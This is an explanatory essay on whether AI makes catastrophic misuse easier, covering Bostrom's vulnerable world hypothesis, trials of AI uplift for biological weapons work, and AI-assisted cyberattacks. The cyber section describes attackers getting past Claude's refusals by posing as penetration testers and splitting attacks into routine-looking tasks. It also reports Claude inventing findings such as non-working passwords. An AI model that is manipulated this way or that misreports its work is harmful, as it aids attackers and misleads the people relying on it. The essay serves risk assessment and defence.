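Few people want to cause a catastrophe, but this protects everyone else only while causing one is difficult. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if it became easy. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagined that the physicist Leo Szilard had instead discovered in the 1930s that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

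In this "easy nukes" world, secrecy would eventually fail because other scientists would make the same discovery. Governments could ban the materials, but they would never find every piece of glass. Some people would destroy cities out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what happened. Every success rate in the risk chain would be close to 1, so the number of willing people would be almost the only limit on the number of attacks.

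Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The present arrangement, which he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", has three features:

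- States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from carrying out illegal acts.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems when countries' vital interests conflict.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could release a disease that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. He also describes a vulnerability in which only states have the weapons, but the technology gives an advantage to whoever strikes first.

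He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean more than 8,000 people today. Righetti's rates are much lower, but they count only people who would spend a month on a difficult project in a given year. Part of the gap may come from people who are put off by the difficulty, which AI could reduce. An obedient system that could carry out every step for its user would bring the world closer to Bostrom's scenario even if nobody invented a new weapon.

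The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He noted that Bostrom does not claim the world is already vulnerable, but said many people in technology think small groups are becoming able to do more damage. Hanson had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs or hacking. This is a good objection to claims that the trend is already visible. It has less force against predictions of a sudden change, though these still need evidence. Hanson also worried that planning around unlikely extremes produces bad policy, much as extreme cases produce bad law.

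The hypothesis is also hard to test because it sets no date, so a safe century would not refute it. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, though he thinks confidence that it is false would be unreasonable. Continued progress may also produce defences, and he accepts that these can end a period of vulnerability. He recommends developing protective technology faster than dangerous technology, since much depends on which arrives first.

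As a remedy for threats from individuals, Bostrom discusses policing so thorough that it could stop almost anyone preparing mass destruction. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. He deliberately leaves most of the drawbacks aside, but one of them is itself a catastrophic risk. Whoever controlled such a system could use it to find and stop political opponents, so a society that built it to prevent mass murder might permanently lose the ability to remove its rulers.

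## Biological weapons

A contagious disease is the closest real counterpart to Bostrom's easy bomb because, once released, it spreads without further effort from the attacker. Researchers have measured how much AI helps with two steps towards a biological weapon, planning and laboratory work, using harmless stand-ins for the dangerous parts. Most of these studies tested novices, and there is less evidence about trained scientists.

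### Plans and problems on a computer

In early experiments, AI barely helped people write plans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of this work, describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 made answers at most slightly more accurate than internet access did, a difference that could have been due to chance. RAND, an American research organisation, likewise found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model.

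By 2025 the results looked different. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People who used the Claude 4 models scored much higher, and their plans contained substantially fewer mistakes that would have ruined the project. Anthropic acknowledged that such trials leave out materials, hands-on skill and persistence.

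A broader study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Some were multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems, and others were programming projects for which participants had up to 13 hours. Ten participants with no scientific background alternated between working with AI and working without it. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked either with AI or without it. With the leading models of mid-2025, novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

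Experts had also attempted four of the eight sets with the internet but no AI, and novices with AI beat them on three. This comparison may favor the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models often did better alone than when a novice used them, because novices were getting expert-level answers and sometimes making them worse. Many of these pairs would have an uplift below 1 if measured against the AI alone.

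### The Active Site trial

When a task is done on a computer, an AI model's answer is the finished product, but somebody still has to carry out laboratory instructions. According to a post for METR (2026) by one of its co-authors, the largest laboratory trial was meant to find out whether a novice could use an AI model to do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do. Nobody knew this in early 2025, even though an OpenAI model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

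*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial run in the summer of 2025 by Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology. Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates. Half had a background in biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of experience with the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

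Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request from a long inventory. Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. Together these resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

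Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without it (6.6 percent). AI gave no visible help with finishing the whole sequence, but the numbers are so small that two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

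An analysis added afterwards pooled all five tasks. It estimated that novices' success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI as with the internet alone, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in every 100 novices could manage a task with the internet alone, the central estimate implies that 28 would manage it with AI, and the interval runs from 15 to 52. The results fit a modest benefit best, but they are also compatible with no benefit or slight harm.

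The clearest gain was in growing cells. About 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance in the full sample, but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. With more time, some of that progress might have led to completed tasks.

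The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. Active Site supplied the laboratory and all the materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But a determined attacker could spend more than eight weeks and would have newer models.

The result surprised almost everyone who had tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, with a median of 40 percent. After learning the result, the respondents lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Such an outbreak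 could result from a laboratory accident or an attack, and had to cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

In the AI scenario of Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, another 10 percent of science graduates become able to do the laboratory work. An increase that large is close to the most the trial's core result allows, and the trial used simplified tasks. His scenario therefore looks too pessimistic for the models of mid-2025, though it may not be for later ones.

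### Bad advice or unskilled hands

A novice can fail because of a bad plan or bad technique, and the headline figures don't separate the two. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tried to distinguish them using the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Their team came from RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats. They focused on the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces from a collection and a suitable way to join them. A person can make both choices entirely on a computer, so a good AI adviser should have made them easy.

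The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 participants as having requested the right pieces. Since only 12 completed the task, poor technique seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and then used those instead. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at what each person used in their last attempt and found that only 29 had reached the hands-on step with a workable plan. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41 percent, which is about twice the rate the original count implied.

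Wrong advice from AI therefore explains part of the null result but leaves much of it unexplained, since 17 people never requested any materials for this task and another 17 failed despite having a workable plan. The people who found a workable plan were probably more capable than the rest, so 41 percent may overstate how well an average novice would do with good advice. These counts also cover only the AI group, and without matching counts for the internet group, it is hard to say how far ahead the AI users would have been with correct advice.

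Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that the 2025 models had coped much worse with badly written questions, which novices tend to ask. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan, and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. This estimate is generous for the reason just given, and it covers only one of the three core tasks.

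Only a new trial can settle the matter, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters what a repeat would find. The median forecast was that 7 percent of an AI group would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. The forecasters answered before the reanalysis appeared, and they had just learned that their earlier forecasts were too optimistic, so they may have overcorrected. They also said that if a repeat found that 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, they would raise their estimate of the chance of a very large outbreak to 0.7 percent, roughly double their original figure.

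### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Since Aum Shinrikyo failed to make effective weapons from bacteria, tacit knowledge has been a standard reason for doubting that amateurs could make biological weapons. If the necessary skill comes only from practice, a model can't teach it through explanations, however complete they are.

People who consider this a strong barrier can point to the laboratory results. Most participants failed, despite having weeks to practise, free materials and some of the best AI models then available. Even among those with a workable plan for the DNA task, more failed than succeeded. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some skills, such as keeping a sample sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

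Experience also teaches a scientist what to do next when the results are confusing, and current AI is weak at this too. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had made a decision, and asked the agents to choose the next step. Across 20 such decisions, the best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria, which came from what the laboratory had decided. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT similarly found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory, according to Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

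The best case on the other side comes from SecureBio. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, and can learn to follow a full procedure and recognise common failures in weeks to months. Learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years, but they think the simplest path to misuse requires only the foundational skills. Those skills are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and thousands of students, some still at school, take part in a yearly competition to engineer living things.

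Some of the trial's results support them. More than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive without any AI, although the organisers had expected this task to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. Anthropic had seen something similar in a 2024 pilot, where all eight participants did surprisingly well at basic laboratory tasks and Claude gave no measurable advantage. The pilot is weak evidence because it was small and tested only simple procedures.

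Robots could also do some of the laboratory work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on computer tasks relevant to biosecurity, found that leading models match or exceed human experts. It also includes an experiment in which an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which successfully assembled DNA. Such a robot reduces the manual skill a person needs, but they still have to obtain the robot and notice when it goes wrong.

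Both sides accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire, but they disagree about whether a catastrophic attack requires it, and no ethical experiment can test that directly. The low completion rate in an eight-week trial doesn't refute Jia and colleagues, who say that learning the skills they think sufficient could take up to several months. But Righetti's estimates suggest that most people who start such a project would give up before then. Inexperience probably stops most impulsive attackers but is a much poorer defence against patient ones, and AI that shortens the learning period would weaken it further.

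### Help for trained scientists

A person with a doctorate in biology already has good laboratory technique, but may lack time, knowledge of a neighbouring field, or access to one of the few people who have solved a particular problem. Chan and colleagues expect experts to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting from AI. They add that even a small improvement could matter more to a team with specialists, private data and advanced equipment.

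The most detailed public evidence on this comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, which Anthropic judges against two thresholds. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known kind of chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. In its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, as a precaution, and concluded that it fell short of CB-2.

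Part of the evidence came from specialists who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. The biologists rated that help a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet rated any of the company's models as equal to a world-leading specialist.

Anthropic also asked five teams to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using AI and had 16 hours. Two teams had specialists in plant disease, and three had microbiologists from other areas. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best non-specialist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Five teams are too few for firm conclusions, but the result fits the idea that AI can help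 a trained scientist work in a neighbouring field.

Expertise also protects people from the model's mistakes. Testers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, doses that were guesses, and reassurances that the model withdrew as soon as they were challenged. Users who knew what to challenge caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their plans. Reilly and colleagues saw a related effect in their laboratory test, where one-sentence hints showed that agents had relevant knowledge they had failed to use. An expert can supply such a hint and a novice usually can't, so the same model may be considerably more useful to the expert.

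Results for the next model, released in November, were moderately higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes graders' estimates that teams using Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without it, compared with 8.4 days for teams using Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" by the model and again decided that it had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what score would have changed the company's mind, and doubted that this way of testing would reveal a dangerous jump in advance.

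Anthropic has nonetheless sounded more worried in its public statements. In 2025 it said it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) goes further, stating that Fable 5 outperforms experts at some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". A model can do this and still fall short of CB-2, which requires it to stand in for a top specialist through a whole project.

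These judgements rest largely on small exercises that the developer designed, ran and interpreted, and a company has commercial reasons to present its model as both powerful and safe. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, urged Anthropic to run larger human trials, develop new tests with third parties and commission independent risk assessments. A laboratory trial with trained scientists would be especially valuable, since the Active Site trial appears to have no equivalent for them.

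### Biological design models

Biologists also use specialised models trained on protein or DNA sequences. These can predict the effect of changing a sequence, or propose a new sequence with a desired property. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The survey examined 57 of the most advanced tools in detail, and 61.5 percent of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

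Scientists have used AI models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. Nobody has published a new human pathogen that AI designed from start to finish. Such a pathogen would have to spread between people, make them ill and get past their immune systems, and a newly designed one could fail at any of these. Its maker would also have to obtain the DNA, possibly from a company that screens orders, and then test the result.

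For now, design models mainly extend what skilled people can do. General-purpose AI could give less skilled users some of that ability by running the specialised tools for them. Claude has already independently designed new proteins that worked in laboratory tests.

### Five cases from Anthropic's records

Laboratory experiments use volunteers, so they reveal little about who seeks AI's help with dangerous biology in practice. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases from its own records, and said that to its knowledge no private company had published such evidence before. It withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries.

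In the first case, in May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that would help a mosquito-borne virus spread and escape the immune system. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. In the second, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher probably had access to samples of the virus. Anthropic's filters kept this person on its weakest models, and the company judged that those models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

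The third researcher used the much stronger Opus 5, through a reseller, to write a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was about the genes that relatives of the smallpox virus use to disable immune defences. The last two cases involved toxins. One researcher built a collection of venom components and a system for generating improved versions; the stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines. Another redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports. The filters target known weapons with catastrophic potential, so they let through most of the work in these three cases.

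Anthropic did not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it could not have determined their intent from their messages. A toxin that paralyses can be the starting point for a medicine. Knowing which genes make a virus dangerous helps people design vaccines and spot threatening strains early, but it could also help someone make a more dangerous virus.

The suspicious circumstances are ambiguous too. All five users got around Anthropic's restrictions on where people can use Claude, but a scientist with innocent aims in a restricted country would have had to do the same. Military institutes develop vaccines as well as weapons. Vague progress reports might conceal a weapons project or protect unpublished work from rivals. The scientists themselves might not know the purpose of their research. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which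 employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

Some or all of these cases may therefore not be misuse. Anthropic presented them as evidence of significant dual-use research linked to states that concern it, "not of the imminence" of biological threats that Claude makes worse. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

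The scientists in Anthropic's five cases already had expertise, and they used AI mostly to do their existing work faster. The most common fear about AI and biological weapons is instead that it will make them easier for less skilled people and states to develop. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who considered this the chief threat. Seventy percent of them believed that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of somebody developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years.

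## Cyberattacks

An intruder carries out almost all of a cyberattack by sending commands to computers, and an AI agent can send those commands itself. A biological attack, by contrast, still takes weeks of laboratory work, even with good advice. There is also more evidence about real cyberattackers, because AI companies have caught many of them at work.

### The stages of an intrusion

Most intrusions follow roughly the same steps. The attackers choose a target and search its computers for a weakness. They use the weakness to get in, collect passwords and spread from machine to machine until they reach something valuable. Then they copy, lock or break it, and often leave themselves a hidden way back.

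In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for cyber espionage. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work.

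People chose the targets. Claude surveyed several at once, looked for weaknesses and wrote the code to exploit them. It then reported its findings, and a person decided whether to go ahead. People also approved the use of stolen passwords on sensitive systems and made the final decision about which data to take. In one example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the result.

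Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to carry out cyberattacks. The attackers got around this by posing as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences. Their software also divided each attack into small tasks that looked routine on their own. The sustained activity exposed them, but only after the campaign was under way.

Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic also had no comparable campaign without AI to measure against. The 80 to 90 percent figure therefore measures how the group divided the work between people and AI, not how much the AI helped a group that already employed skilled hackers.

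### Scale and speed in 2026

Within a year, much less powerful attackers were working in a similar way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers ranged from suspected Russian spies to a lone political activist. Humans still selected the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

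The Russian operation matched public reporting on a group known as Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly government, military and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI agents set up websites, sent deceptive emails and monitored whether security products detected the group's malicious software. When a product did, the agents rewrote the software until the product no longer detected it. People intervened mainly to refine the agents' instructions. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from one government authority in North Africa.

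Criminals also became faster. Anthropic investigated several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. Another broke into a software supplier and used that access to steal the data of roughly 200 of its customers. The same affiliate collected login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In a separate intrusion, attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

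A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations. Its AI agents kept looking for unknown flaws in security products while its members were away, and one automated process found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. A lone French-speaking activist pursued 42 targets connected with European politics and broke into at least 14 of them. The activist also used tens of millions of stolen or leaked records to build a search engine that let anyone look up supporters of a political movement by name.

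These were the most notable cases Anthropic found, so they are weak evidence about the average attacker. The company could see what people did with Claude, but it sometimes had to rely on their boasts about the results. More automation did not always mean more harm, since a human directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions.

The methods were also familiar, such as stolen passwords and outdated software. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has made the same observation about other incidents. It found that attackers' AI tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked, and attributed the danger to greater speed, scale and persistence at lower cost (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). A lone activist can use these tools in place of a team of accomplices, though a well-staffed spy agency may gain only convenience.

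### The 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show what attackers usually ask AI to do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined a larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose these from a larger number of bans because they had enough detail about each account to classify its activity using ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE.

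Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 69 percent developed attack tools, usually malware, and 65 percent tried to disguise files or code. About 56 percent used it to gather data from victims' machines. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it to spread between machines inside a network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56 out of 100, compared with 47 for the whole group.

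The risk score adds the apparent threat from the user, the AI's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards live operations inside victims' networks, but accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, which fits the idea that AI lets less skilled people do more advanced work. But the score doesn't measure damage. Because it is a sum, an account can score highly on some parts without any known victim. In one of the study's hypothetical examples, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally creates a program that could spread by itself, and the case still registers as a concern.

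More importantly, the sample leaves out attackers who used other companies' models or ran an open-weight model on their own computers, as well as anyone who avoided detection, who may be the most careful attackers. The study has no comparison group working without AI, so it cannot measure how much AI helped the attackers, and it does not give the proportion of attacks that succeeded. A count of banned accounts also cannot show what share of all cyberattacks involve AI. The study is best read as a description of what detected Claude users attempted.

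### What the strongest models can do

Anthropic found no use of its most capable models, the Mythos and Fable models, in the cyber cases it disclosed. Past attacks are therefore a poor guide to what the best models could do for someone who got unrestricted access to them.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Some of its tests are self-contained puzzles, and others are "cyber ranges", simulated networks where a model must complete a long attack. Before April 2025, no model could solve the expert-level puzzles. A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of them. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range with a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours.

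AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in expert working time, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview then exceeded this trend. It succeeded every time on the six longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, so the tests were too easy to measure its limit.

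A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. In both, the model started with network access and faced no defenders. AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research and has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took control of the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI has not yet published results for the newer Mythos models on this range.

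In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra. At that price, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended.

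Irregular, an outside evaluator, concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model scored 100 percent on individual tests of both attacking networks and finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94 and 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, it scored 52 percent, compared with Sol's 51. The models are improving quickly at breaking in but, on this evidence, hardly at all at staying hidden, so an alert security team may still be a serious obstacle.

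Developers also rate their own models as highly capable attackers. Guru and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws. According to the blog post *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without step-by-step guidance, or if it can plan and carry out an attack on a protected target when given only a goal. The Zero Energy result comes close to meeting the second criterion.

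Many real networks are easier to enter than AISI's hardest cyber range. When models from four companies reached real systems during tests in the summer of 2026, most got in using basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

### From theft to catastrophe

The attackers in Anthropic's cyber cases mostly spied, stole and extorted. Such attacks can bankrupt a company or expose a dissident to the police, and nobody can make stolen medical records private again. But victims can usually get their computers running again within days or weeks. To kill people on a catastrophic scale, a cyberattack would probably have to deprive a very large population of power, water or medical care long enough for emergency supplies to run out.

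Causing lasting, widespread damage to infrastructure is considerably harder than getting into a network. In December 2015 attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours by operating equipment by hand. To do lasting damage, an attacker would need to understand the machinery at a particular plant, defeat safety devices that may not be connected to any computer, and destroy parts that take months to replace. They would then have to repeat this at many sites before the operators could react.

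The AI model Mythos Preview completed the Cooling Tower cyber range three times. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes the range as a simulation of an industrial control system, the kind that runs machinery in power stations and factories. The result suggests that an AI agent can carry out the computer side of an attack on a small, undefended plant, but it gives little indication of how long a real plant would be out of action.

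Shared suppliers could make it easier to hit many sites at once. The ShinyHunters affiliate that reached 200 organisations through one software company was after data, but someone who wanted to cause damage could use the same approach against a company that supplies many utilities. In another of Anthropic's cases, attackers who broke into an energy company said they could control the current in electric-car chargers in customers' homes. If that was true and they controlled enough chargers, they might have been able to disturb the local grid by switching them all on or off at once.

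Most attackers have reasons not to go this far. An extortionist needs a victim who can still pay, and a spy wants the network to keep running. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change their goals. States have more reason to want the ability to disable infrastructure. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* covers a speech by the NCSC's chief executive, who linked three-quarters of attacks on UK infrastructure to hostile states. Fear of retaliation probably discourages states from causing mass casualties in peacetime, but it would deter them less reliably during a war.

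*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC considers it "highly likely" that someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Such an attack on a group of hospitals could kill patients by delaying their treatment without coming close to causing mass death.

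None of the published cases comes close to a catastrophe, and the range results don't show that today's models could enable an ordinary criminal to cause one. A catastrophe would more plausibly come from a state at war, or from a future model that could handle the industrial stages for one of the few people who want mass destruction. A cyberattack could also contribute indirectly by giving someone a more dangerous tool. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days but failed in its stated goal of gaining access to an unreleased Claude model.

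### The balance between offence and defence

AI helps people find security flaws, whether to exploit or repair them. The *offence-defence balance* compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent such an attack. If AI reduces both equally, attackers and defenders may both do more without either gaining an advantage. The balance changes if one side can use AI sooner or benefits more from each flaw it finds.

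Software makers released fixes at record rates in the summer of 2026. In November Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The project that maintains Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Martin reported that Horne credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

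Attackers exploit only some of the flaws that people find, but if that share stays the same, they exploit more flaws as the total grows. If they exploited 1 in every 100, for example, an increase in the total from 50,000 to 100,000 would raise the number exploited from 500 to 1,000. These counts don't measure harm, since attackers might use one flaw against thousands of organisations and another against a single victim. Many of the newly recorded flaws had also existed for years, and some of the increase comes from defenders finding them before attackers did.

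Evidence about attacks is still unsettled. In early November, British officials said that experts had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true if some attackers began using AI for attacks they would have made anyway.

In September Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A criminal loses little if an agent crashes a stranger's server, while a hospital can't let an agent change the systems its doctors rely on without careful testing. In its annual review, though, the agency expected defenders to keep the "structural advantage", because they own their networks and can monitor and change them, but said they would need investment and discipline to benefit from it.

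Guru and colleagues similarly expect a difficult transition, after which AI will help defenders more than attackers. They argue that developers will be able to find flaws before they release new software. A patch can protect everyone who installs it, while an attacker has to break into each victim separately. But a patch protects nobody until someone writes and installs it, and there is a backlog despite efforts such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing to prepare defenders for stronger models. A published patch can also help attackers work out what the flaw was, so organisations that are slow to install it may be in more danger than before.

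Security updates are likely to be slowest where failure would do the most harm. Power stations and water works often run equipment that is decades old and difficult to switch off for an update. The NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably be using AI to exploit known flaws in ageing technology at scale across critical infrastructure. AI could therefore make a software company with a good security team safer while leaving a local water supplier more exposed.

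## How AI companies block harmful users

The hackers whom Anthropic caught using Claude had to send every instruction to Anthropic's computers. A company that *hosts* a model this way lets people use it without giving them a copy, so it can check who is asking, block answers, keep records and close accounts. A company loses these powers over an open-weight model once somebody downloads it.

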